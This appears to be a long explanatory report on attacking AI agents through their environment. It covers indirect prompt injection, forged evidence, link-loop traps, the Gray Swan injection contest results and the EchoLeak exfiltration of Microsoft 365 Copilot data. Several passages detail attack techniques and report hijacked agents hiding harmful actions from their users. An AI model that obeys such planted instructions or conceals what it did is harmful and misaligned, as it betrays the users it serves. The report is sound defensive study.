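# Environmental manipulation as a threat model for AI agents

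## What it means to attack an agent through its environment

Environmental manipulation means attacking an AI agent by changing what it observes. An agent here is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps. It reads an inbox or a web page, chooses an action, carries it out with a tool, and looks at the result. Anyone who controls part of what the agent observes can influence what it does without breaking into the model or contacting its user. The attacker may own a web page that the agent visits, send an email to an inbox it will later search, or alter a road sign in front of its camera.

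The best-known way to attack an agent through its environment is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides a command in content the agent will read. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. But an attacker can also mislead an agent with a false document that contains no command, which a defence that looks for commands would miss. A recurring question is whether any single property of an agent, such as knowing who issued an instruction or holding firmly to its goal, could protect it against all of these attacks.

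### The agent loop

Most current agents consist of a large language model and ordinary software that turns some of the model's text into actions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, describes a typical arrangement. A conversation is a list of messages, one of which lists the available tools. These are programs that the model can call to fetch a web page, run code or send an email. The model calls a tool by writing a message addressed to it. The software runs the tool, adds the output to the conversation as a new message and runs the model again on the longer list. This repeats until the model writes a message that ends its turn. A tool's output from step three is still in the model's input at step twenty, unless the conversation has grown so long that the software drops the older parts.

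Every message has a role: system for OpenAI's own messages, developer for whoever built the application, user for the person typing, assistant for the model's output, and tool for whatever a program sends back. The application assigns these roles, so a web page cannot change its own role from tool to user in the application's records. The problem arises when the software converts the conversation into a single stream of tokens (words or pieces of words), with the roles marked by tags in the same stream, and the model predicts what comes next. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases. A programmer can pass a database its command and the user's data separately, and the database will then never run the data as a command. A language model has no such separation between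 instructions and data. Developers train models to respect the tags, but how reliably models use them to identify the source of a message has to be tested.

An agent's principals are the parties whose instructions it should follow. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, distinguishes principals from third parties, whose interests matter but whose instructions carry no authority. A shorter companion piece, Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, lists three principals: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. OpenAI gives system messages the most authority, followed by developer messages and then user messages. It gives no authority to tool outputs, quoted text or images, so a command in them is treated as information rather than as an instruction.

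As an exception, principals can lend authority to a document. A user who asks a coding agent to add a feature expects it to follow the project's README file, and an agent that ignored every instruction it found in a file would work poorly. OpenAI also concedes that its production models do not yet fully behave as OpenAI's own document prescribes.

### The threat model

Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, put the attack into a formula. They treat an agent as a function A that takes a task q and an environment e, meaning everything its tools return, and gives a response A(q, e). The attacker replaces e with an altered environment t(e), and the attack has an effect when

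A(q, t(e)) ≠ A(q, e).

An attacker usually wants to cause particular actions, such as any payment to a certain account, rather than just any change in what the agent does. If G is the set of these actions, the attack succeeds when A(q, t(e)) is in G and A(q, e) is not. The attacker changes only the environment, so the request q and the model A are the same in both cases. In a real run, the agent observes the environment piece by piece and chooses each action based on the task and everything it has observed so far, so altering one piece can be enough.

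Since the definition compares two environments, a good test needs both. *AgentLSD* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents that do security work, runs the same challenge with and without a planted trap and keeps everything else the same, so researchers can attribute a change in behaviour to the trap. A model's behaviour can also vary from run to run, so researchers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. This rate means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

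The attacker in this model can change what tools return, for instance by pushing a page up the search rankings or adding documents to a knowledge base. If the agent is a robot, the attacker can also change what its cameras and receivers register. The attacker has no access to the model's weights, system prompt or internal state. The agent can check its observations against one another and express doubt, but Zhan and colleagues assume that it has no independent way to find out what is true. They rate the attack as most feasible where agents pick third-party tools by their advertised descriptions or search documents that users contribute, moderately feasible for web search, and less feasible for closed systems that call only fixed interfaces. They also point out that deferring to retrieved sources leads an agent to invent fewer facts but makes it easier to fool.

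A jailbreak differs from an environmental attack because the user writes the hostile text, so the attack comes in through q. Poisoned training data changes A before anyone gives it a task. An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for a cleaned-up desktop and loses all the files, in which case A(q, e) was already bad. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, also separates data poisoning, direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and misuse, according to the OECD's summary.

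Some cases are borderline. For example, a user may paste an article into a message without noticing a command at the end of it, so the attacker's text arrives under the user's role. This still counts as an environmental attack, because the attacker altered only the article. OpenAI wants the model to treat such text as if the user had quoted it, and to ask before doing anything with serious consequences.

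### Four ways to interfere with an invoice

Suppose a finance manager tells an agent to pay this month's invoice from a supplier. The agent can read the company's mail and files, open the supplier's web portal and make bank transfers.

An attacker might get a doctored copy of the invoice into the inbox. The copy contains a sentence, perhaps in white letters on a white background, that orders AI systems to send the money to another account. This is a planted instruction, and it works if the agent mistakes a stranger's order for one it should follow.

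The attacker could instead forge a letter in which the supplier announces that it has changed banks. When the agent looks up the supplier's current details, it finds the letter and pays the wrong account. As far as it can tell, it has done exactly what the manager asked. Human clerks fall for such letters too. False evidence is untrue content of this sort, which changes what the agent believes without giving it any instructions.

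In a structural trap, the attacker changes the portal's links instead of the account number. The invoice page now links to a confirmation page, which links to a verification page, which links back to the invoice. The agent follows this loop until it reaches its step limit, and the supplier is never paid. The agent's beliefs about the supplier and the debt may be true the whole time.

In signal tampering, the attacker alters the raw data an agent receives rather than its readable content. The invoice arrives as a scan with pixel changes that are too small for a person to notice but make the model misread a digit of the account number. A robot could be attacked similarly with a spoofed position signal, or with a pattern that makes its vision system misclassify an object.

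Real attacks mix these. *LoopTrap* (2026) describes injected text that interferes with an agent's judgement of whether it has finished, so the agent keeps working and runs up computing costs. The attack uses planted text to cause the same damage as a structural trap. A filter for suspicious text might stop it, but would find nothing in the portal's circle of links.

### The confused deputy

The idea of tricking a program into misusing its authority is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX and gave it permission to write files there so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. Because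 the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler cannot refuse to write in other directories, because users have good reasons to ask for that, and a list of forbidden files would need revision whenever someone added a sensitive one. He traces the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, with no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. He proposes using capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. Users would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, so someone with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to pass on.

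An agent with a payment tool is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. It holds the manager's authority to move money and takes in text from strangers, and the bank sees only that an authorised program has asked for a transfer. The compiler wrote its statistics and its debugging output in separate operations, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. That fix is harder to apply to a language model, because the manager's request and the stranger's text feed into the same prediction. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises builders to constrain its actions with ordinary, deterministic software.

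Capabilities may still be useful in such an environment. If the manager's permission covered payments only to the supplier's account on file, neither the doctored invoice nor the forged letter could redirect the money, though a supplier that really had changed banks would have to wait until a person intervened. The analogy fits the forged letter less well, because there the agent uses the right authority for the right purpose but is wrong about a fact.

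### Google DeepMind's six categories

*AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, posted on SSRN in March 2026) offers what it presents as the first systematic framework for attacks of this kind. It sorts the attacks by which part of the agent's operation they target.

| Category | Target | Example | Nearest kind of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Commands in a page's code that a browser does not display | Planted instruction, sometimes delivered by signal tampering |
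| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Slanted or authoritative-sounding wording | False evidence, in part |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | Fabricated records in a knowledge base | False evidence or planted instruction, stored for later |
| Behavioural control | Action | Text that induces an agent to send out private data | Planted instruction |
| Systemic | Many agents together | A fabricated financial report that sets off a chain of trades | Often false evidence |
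| Human-in-the-loop | The human overseer | Output designed to wear down a reviewer | Any; the category describes the victim |

The six categories classify attacks by where they land and the four kinds by what the attacker has put into the environment, so the two schemes don't map one-to-one. Franklin and colleagues accept that their categories also overlap. A hidden sentence can be content injection because of where it is hidden and behavioural control because of what it makes the agent do. The four kinds are more useful for choosing a defence, because a forged bank letter and a hidden command may both end in the same stolen payment but call for different precautions.

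Each scheme also has gaps. The DeepMind framework has no category for a lone agent stuck in a circle of links; its nearest category, the congestion trap, involves many agents pursuing one scarce resource. The framework covers web pages and other digital resources, so it mentions tampered road signs only as a comparison. The four kinds don't fit biased wording well. A page that accurately calls a product the industry standard can bias an agent's summary without containing a falsehood or a command. What Franklin and colleagues call persona hyperstition, in which public talk about a model's personality feeds back into its behaviour, works partly through retraining. To that extent, it changes A and falls outside the threat model.

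The evidence for the categories is uneven. Franklin and colleagues cite Verma and Yadav, who found that instructions hidden in the code of 280 web pages altered models' summaries in 15 to 29% of cases, depending on the model. Evtimov and colleagues, using their WASP benchmark, partly diverted web agents in up to 86% of scenarios but achieved the attacker's full goal much less often. Franklin and colleagues' paper describes a more theoretical danger from systemic and human-in-the-loop traps. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI* quotes a stronger claim that Franklin made on X, that "every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks". The paper is more reliable on this point, and it describes one systemic trap, which scatters a command in harmless-looking fragments across several sources, as "currently more hypothetical".

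### Four candidate protections

Instruction provenance is reliable knowledge of who issued an instruction, which the agent uses to decide whether the instruction has authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* assumes the agent has this knowledge, because it gives every instruction an authority level and lets the higher level win in a conflict. An agent with this knowledge would recognise that the order in the doctored invoice came from the invoice, and would not follow it. Provenance is less help when the user has lent authority to a source that an attacker can edit. OpenAI imagines a user who tells an agent to follow the security procedures on the company wiki, where an attacker has added a step that turns off two-factor authentication. The agent knows the step came from the wiki, and the user did authorise the wiki, but the step is still hostile. Provenance also doesn't help with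 the forged bank letter, because the letter contains no instruction.

An agent has goal stability if only those with the authority to change its assigned goal can change it. OpenAI has a rule to this effect, which allows a model to pursue only goals that follow from the instructions that apply to it. The manager may still change her mind, and an agent that refused to go along would be showing stubbornness rather than goal stability. Goal stability should help against planted instructions that would substitute a new task. It is less clear how it would help against the forged letter, because the agent that pays the wrong account is still trying to pay the supplier.

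Calibrated trust means believing a source only as much as its reliability and the chance of forgery warrant. Suppose that a genuine notice of a new bank account comes with one invoice in a hundred, and a forged notice with one in two hundred. With no other evidence, a notice is then genuine with probability 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.005), or two in three. That is high enough to add a note to the supplier's file but far too low to make a large transfer, so the agent should have someone call the supplier on a number it already had. A convincing letterhead does not change the probability if the forger can copy it. OpenAI similarly says that instructions in a file checked into the current project deserve more trust than those in a stray text file in a downloads folder, and that instructions on a random web page deserve none. Facts on web pages still deserve some trust, because an agent that believed nothing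 on the web could not look anything up there.

Least privilege, an old principle of computer security, means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. David C passes on a simple version for language models, in which a model processing text from some party should have its privileges reduced to those of that party. An agent would then have no access to payment tools while reading mail from strangers. OpenAI proposes a written scope for each task that lists the permitted tools, a maximum cost and a time after which the agent must stop. Such limits would at least stop the agent from circling the supplier's portal indefinitely. These measures reduce what a fooled agent can do, but they don't make it harder to fool. They can also be too strict, since people who must confirm every trivial action get used to clicking yes.

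## Web pages that give orders: a public contest against 13 models

Planted instructions are almost as old as the applications that let language models read outside text. In 2022, Perez and Ribeiro described how a user could type a command that overrode an application's instructions. In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form, in which an attacker plants the command in text that the application reads. Security researchers have since used this method against commercial products, including Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and the coding agent Devin. These demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but not how often it works or which models resist it best.

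A public contest called the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena produced better figures. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it for three weeks with help from AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and from the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants, competing for $40,000 in prizes, made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of attempts, and hijacked every model at least once.

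### How the contest worked

The organisers wrote 41 scenarios, each beginning partway through an ordinary task. In 18 of them the agent used tools in areas such as online shopping, healthcare or finance. In 15 it wrote or reviewed code, sometimes in copies of real open-source projects. In the other eight it operated a website through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. The participant controlled one piece of text in the agent's surroundings, such as a product review, a comment in a code file or an advertisement in a sidebar. The agent read this text and then took a single turn, in which it could call several tools.

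In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check the inbox for urgent messages. One email looks like marketing and contains text written by a contest participant. Another warns about a contract deadline, and the attack succeeds if the agent marks that warning as read and leaves it out of its summary. The organisers chose harmful actions that resembled the agent's normal work. An agent that sorts email needs permission to mark messages as read, so least privilege would not have prevented this attack.

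Participants usually had to hide the attack from the user as well. Most users read only an agent's final reply, since the full record of its tool calls is long and tedious. If an agent pays a thief and reports that everything went well, the user may go weeks without knowing to call the bank.

Two automated judges decided whether an attack had succeeded. The first was an ordinary program that checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. The second was a language model that read the transcript, with the participant's text removed, and scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, one of which was always concealment. The reply had to score above 7 on each. The organisers used both judges in 32 scenarios, only the first in seven and only the second in two, so nine scenarios did not test both the harmful action and concealment.

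The success rate is the number of successes divided by all attempts, including trial runs that participants never submitted for judging. Participants submitted about 68,000 attacks, a quarter of all attempts. The site gave the models random aliases so that participants could not pick a target by its reputation.

### What the participants achieved

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, which exclude four scenarios from a preliminary round. They beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. They also beat SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained specifically to resist prompt injection. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants do not seem to have been running out of ideas when the contest ended.

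These rates understate how often the agents did harm, because most attacks counted as successes only if the agent also concealed the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about 53% of those cases, which gives its 8.5% rate. Opus 4.5 concealed it in only 24% of cases, so its 0.5% rate implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was harder to hijack than the older Nova 1 Premier, but more likely to conceal the harmful action once hijacked.

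Agents were most vulnerable when using tools (4.8%), followed by computer use (3.1%) and coding (2.5%). Dziemian and colleagues built the coding scenarios from transcripts of real coding agents, and they suggest that these scenarios looked more like the data developers use for safety training. If so, some of the agents' resistance depended on familiarity and might not carry over to new situations.

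### Attacks that work on many models

To test whether attacks transferred between models, the organisers reran 2,679 successful ones on all 13 models and two others. About 53% worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, but only 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks in the set that had originally beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that had originally beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

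Dziemian and colleagues infer that attacks on the more robust models exploit deeper weaknesses in how language models follow instructions. A simpler explanation is that only strong attacks succeed against a robust model, and these need not exploit a different kind of weakness. Either way, a company can't assume that its model is safe because nobody has attacked it specifically.

The organisers also looked for near-copies of the same attack that worked in different scenarios. They converted each successful attack into a vector representing its meaning and grouped those with a similarity above 0.8. The largest group contained 63 attacks, all by one participant, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The participant told the agent it was inside a simulation and presented a fake control panel for it. No single text worked in all 21 scenarios, but the participant needed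 to change only a few words or a sentence to adapt the template.

A broader classification sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. The most successful, imitating the model's own reasoning, worked in 4.3% of attempts, compared with an average of about 3.2% for the whole contest. Telling the agent to stop thinking critically worked in 4.1%, and promises or threats in 4.0%. The organisers had switched off extended reasoning for most of the models, so the success rate of fake reasoning may differ when it is on. In the reruns, the best strategies included fake user messages and fake versions of the markers that separate messages. Both target the cues a model needs to tell whose text it is reading. Later experiments on role confusion examine why this works.

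### Capability and robustness

More capable models were not reliably harder to hijack. The organisers compared the rate at which attacks on each model succeeded with the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31. Stronger models tended to be slightly more robust, but capability would account for only about a tenth of the variation in attack success (0.31² ≈ 0.10). With so few models, a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.3).

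Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, but participants' attacks succeeded at a rate of 8.5% against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Among Anthropic's models, the rate fell as capability rose, from 1.3% for the small Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than capability. The results give little reason to expect that greater intelligence alone will stop agents from following planted instructions.

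### What the rates mean

Attackers in the contest saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Someone who plants a command on a public web page usually knows neither which agents will visit nor what their users have asked for. The organisers also asked vendors to turn off the filters that protect many commercial products. The 8.5% rate therefore does not measure how often a hostile page would hijack a deployed Gemini agent.

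Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, which is reasonable given the information attackers had but not strictly true. The rates average over all participants, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, so an expert could do better than the average. The contest also excluded attacks over several turns, in which the attacker can react to what the agent does.

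The results show that a well-informed attacker can turn any of the 13 models against its user, and they give a fairly stable ranking of the models. They can't give the probability that a particular company's agent will be hijacked next month, because that also depends on how many people try.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

For k independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

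1 − (1 − p)^k.

On another Gray Swan benchmark, which uses only very strong attacks, this formula is nearly right for ten attempts but far too high for a hundred. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. From that rate, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred, but the reported figures were 33.6% and 63%.

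The likely reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose an attack has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average success rate for one attempt is still 4.7% (0.63 × 0.075). After many attempts, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in every vulnerable scenario and in none of the others, so the curve levels off at 63%.

| Attempts | Formula, all scenarios alike | Formula, 63% of scenarios vulnerable | Reported |
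|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 34% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 63% |

Three figures aren't enough to prove that the scenarios divide so neatly. A gradual range of difficulty could produce similar numbers, and so could attackers retrying variations on the same failed idea. If scenario i has success probability pᵢ, the overall success rate after k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k. With more than one attempt, any spread in difficulty makes this average lower than the value the formula gives for the average pᵢ.

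Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a document of test results published with the model, reports an extreme example from a more recent test. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios and succeeded in about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%). All the successes came in one scenario, where the attacker's success rate was about 7.5%. If the scenarios had been equally difficult, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about nine of them.

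The levelling-off is somewhat reassuring for a defender who faces one persistent attacker in one situation, but it doesn't help against an attacker who puts the same command in front of many agents. The expected number of successes is the number of attempts multiplied by the average success rate, however much the rate varies between scenarios. At a rate of 0.5%, a thousand encounters with hostile text lead to five hijackings on average. Anthropic points out that one command on a public page can reach every agent that reads it, without the attacker having to choose a victim.

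### Newer models

Resistance improved considerably but unevenly during 2026. Citing Anthropic's February system card, VentureBeat reported that attackers never succeeded in 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th. Anthropic's safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

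In July, Anthropic published results for Opus 5 on a successor to the Arena, with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked on several models. An attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts was 2.0% against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Among other companies' models, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate, at 16.5%. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%, almost the same as for the older GPT-5.5, and the rates for two other versions of GPT-5.6 were 30.4% and 43.9%. Anthropic does not consider its result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro comparable, because participants had developed the attacks partly against that model.

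Anthropic ran this comparison itself. It tested its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may have had safeguards, so the set-up did not obviously favour Claude. But the attacks were a fixed collection that nobody had adapted to Opus 5. In the original Arena, attacks that worked on weaker models rarely worked on the strongest, so a new and robust model should do well on such a collection even if a dedicated attacker could still succeed against it.

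Anthropic's other tests are meant to involve adaptive attackers, who see how the defence responds and revise the attack. For coding and computer use, Anthropic uses Shade, a Gray Swan tool that automatically searches for better attacks. For web browsing, it uses professional security testers. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against models using extended thinking and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

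| Model | Coding (40 scenarios, 200 attempts each) | Computer use (14 scenarios, 200 attempts each) | Browsing (129 scenarios, 10 attempts each) | Browsing with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23) | 7.14% (7) | 31.5% (81) | 0.08% (1) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7) | 2.25% (4) | 0.93% (9) | 0% (0) |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8) | 0.82% (4) | 29.7% (71) | 0% (0) |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% (13) | 0.54% (1) | 3.70% (11) | 0% (0) |

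Opus 5 is a large improvement on Opus 4.8 in every column. Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, did almost as badly as Opus 4.8 at browsing without safeguards, while the smaller Sonnet 5 did best. This fits the Arena's finding that capability doesn't predict robustness well. Extended thinking didn't help consistently. With thinking, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded less often in coding (7.0%, compared with 17.4% without it) but more often in browsing (31.5%, compared with 17.8%).

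The safeguards in the last column are a product setting called auto mode. It combines probes, which inspect the results of tool calls for planted instructions, with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, and an attack has to get past both. Auto mode also reduced the rate against Mythos 5 from 29.7% to zero, so the zero for Opus 5 is not mainly a result of the model's own resistance. The probes alone do much less. In computer use, they lowered the rate against Opus 4.8 only from 7.1% to 5.1%.

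### Pasted text

Anthropic has released several models since then. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the small Haiku 5.5. Fable 5.2 has been the company's flagship since November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Opus 5.5, released in September, is the most informative case because its resistance improved in one respect and declined in another.

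Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on all the prompt injection evaluations in the document. It also tied for the lowest attack success rate of any model on a Gray Swan benchmark. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the model is more likely than its predecessors to obey malicious instructions in text that users paste into their own messages. Digital Matters found no figure for the size of this decline in resistance.

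Pasted text arrives under the user's role, so the model must infer from the wording alone where the user's request ends and someone else's text begins. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, recommends marking pasted text in user messages. This restores some of the missing information if the application can distinguish typed text from pasted text.

The decline also shows that a model can improve on every test that delivers commands through tools while becoming easier to attack by another route. Someone who looked only at the main injection scores for Opus 5.5 would have missed the decline.

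### How close is a solution?

Some observers took the July results as a breakthrough. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* highlighted the absence of successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026). They have a point, since within two months of Opus 4.8's release Anthropic had cut the attack success rate in browsers without safeguards by almost nine-tenths, and attackers given ten attempts per scenario never succeeded against the full set of defences.

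Others doubt that tests of this kind are conclusive. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues argue that defences need testing against adaptive attackers. Dziemian and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that such attackers can easily get past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. A fixed set of attacks tends to make a defence look stronger than it is, because developers can learn to block those attacks, while a real attacker tries something else when one fails. Gray Swan gave each partner company the Arena attacks on its own models so that the company could strengthen them. This is sensible, but it makes later progress against similar attacks less surprising.

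Anthropic cites the same work and says that fixed benchmarks can create false confidence. Its own tests only partly avoid the problem. Shade developed its coding attacks against earlier models before Anthropic tried them on Opus 5. The browser scenarios came with their attacks already in place, and Anthropic doesn't explain how far the testers could revise them in response to auto mode. For earlier models, Anthropic also reported results from a public programme that paid people to attack the latest version directly. Those participants would have been closer to the attacker Nasr and colleagues have in mind, but the programme for Opus 5 was not ready when the system card came out.

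Even taken at face value, zero successes in 129 scenarios doesn't rule out successful attacks. If the scenarios were a random sample of the situations that browser agents meet, attackers could still succeed in up to 2.3% of those situations, at the 95% confidence level. Attackers also look for situations that the testers missed, rather than choosing them at random.

Testing cannot guarantee that a model will ignore every possible planted instruction, and nobody has proved this of any current model. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Dziemian and colleagues therefore recommend designs that limit what an agent can do and prevent untrusted text from determining its next action, so that the user's safety doesn't depend entirely on the model's resistance.

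## Crafted documents in company assistants: EchoLeak

Unlike participants in the Arena, an outsider attacking a company's internal assistant can't count on it reading their text, because it searches thousands of emails and files and reads only a few for any one question. The outsider can't talk to the assistant either, since it answers only employees. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, by sending an employee one email. They named the attack EchoLeak. The public register of software vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2025-32711.

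### How a company assistant finds its answers

A language model has not seen a company's private files in training, so the assistant looks up relevant passages whenever someone asks a question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, according to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* by Ravia (2025), the head of the team that found the flaw. Copilot puts the passages it finds into the model's input next to the employee's question, and the model answers using both.

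Many systems of this kind split each document into chunks and compare the chunks with the question by means of vectors, much as the Arena's organisers did to group similar attacks. A common measure of how well a chunk d matches a question q is the cosine of the angle between their vectors,

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|),

which is close to 1 when the two are about the same thing. The software passes the highest-scoring chunks to the model. The details of Copilot's search are not public, so Ravia only assumes that it works roughly like this.

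The score doesn't depend on who wrote the chunk. Access controls don't keep out a stranger's email, because they check whether the employee may read a document, and employees may read mail that strangers send them. If an employee asks about the budget for an unannounced product, a confidential spreadsheet and a stranger's email about product budgets can both score highly and end up in the same input.

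Copilot would retrieve a short email on one subject for only a few questions, so the researchers wrote a long one that the software would split into many chunks. Each chunk was presented as a guide to a different workplace subject and carried the same instructions. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various subjects, but does not say how often. If, for example, each of 20 chunks came up for a different 1% of questions, an employee who asked ten questions would have an 89% chance of retrieving at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰), compared with about 10% for a single chunk. An attacker could use the same method to supply false passages that contain no instructions, which would be closer to the later Potemkin experiments.

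### From the inbox to the attacker's server

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, divides the attack into steps that each got past a different safeguard.

The email first had to get past a classifier that Microsoft used to detect planted instructions. The researchers evaded it by addressing the instructions to the employee and never mentioning AI. Ravia attributes the failure partly to a shortage of realistic training examples, but more examples might not be enough. People often email each other requests to collect and summarise documents, and these can use the same words as a command to a model, so a classifier that judges only the wording can't distinguish them.

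The email then stayed in the inbox until the employee asked Copilot a question that made the email seem relevant. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim never has to open the email or follow a link, although someone still has to use Copilot. Nothing at this stage separated outside email from internal documents, which Reddy and Gujral count as a violation of least privilege.

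The model followed the email's instructions. It picked out the most sensitive information it could find in its input and put it in a web address on the attacker's server. Ravia calls this a scope violation, meaning that text from an untrusted source gets the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. It is also an example of Hardy's confused deputy, since Copilot had a right to the data and the attacker did not. Copilot couldn't send email by itself, so the address had to appear in its answer to the employee. Microsoft's software removed outside links from answers, but it missed a less common way of writing links in Markdown, a simple formatting language.

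A link leaks data only when someone clicks it, so the researchers had Copilot write the address as the source of an image. Browsers fetch images automatically, and the request for this one would deliver the data. Microsoft also had a content security policy, which lists the sites from which the browser may load images. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but Microsoft Teams was, and one Teams service would fetch outside addresses on request. The browser contacted Teams, which passed the data on to the attacker's server.

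The employee would have seen at most a broken image. Copilot normally cites the emails and files it draws on, but the planted text also asked the recipient never to refer to the email, so Copilot did not cite it.

### The fix and the damage

Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft published an advisory on 11 June. In the copy reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and lists it as fully mitigated and not exploited. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

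Ravia adds that Microsoft confirmed the flaw had affected no customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. That is fair in that it worked on a live product, but nobody other than the researchers seems to have used it.

Customers have to take Microsoft's word for this, since they may have no record of their own to check. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes the same problem with ShadowLeak, a similar 2025 attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. Hidden instructions in an email led the tool to find sensitive data in a Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from the research service's servers, so the victim's browser and company monitoring might have recorded nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

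According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft began stripping embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content after EchoLeak. In a post on its general approach, Microsoft (2025) distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. The classifier is probabilistic, as is Spotlighting, which marks outside text, for example with a special character between the words, and instructs the model not to obey the marked text. Software that blocks a known route for stolen data is deterministic. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where possible, and it tries to design products so that a successful injection does no harm.

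EchoLeak shows how narrow the guarantees of fixed rules can be. The link remover and the content security policy were both ordinary software that applied such rules, and the researchers did not need luck to bypass either. The link remover covered too few ways of writing a link, and the policy allowed requests to a site that would forward them anywhere.

### Three conditions for data theft

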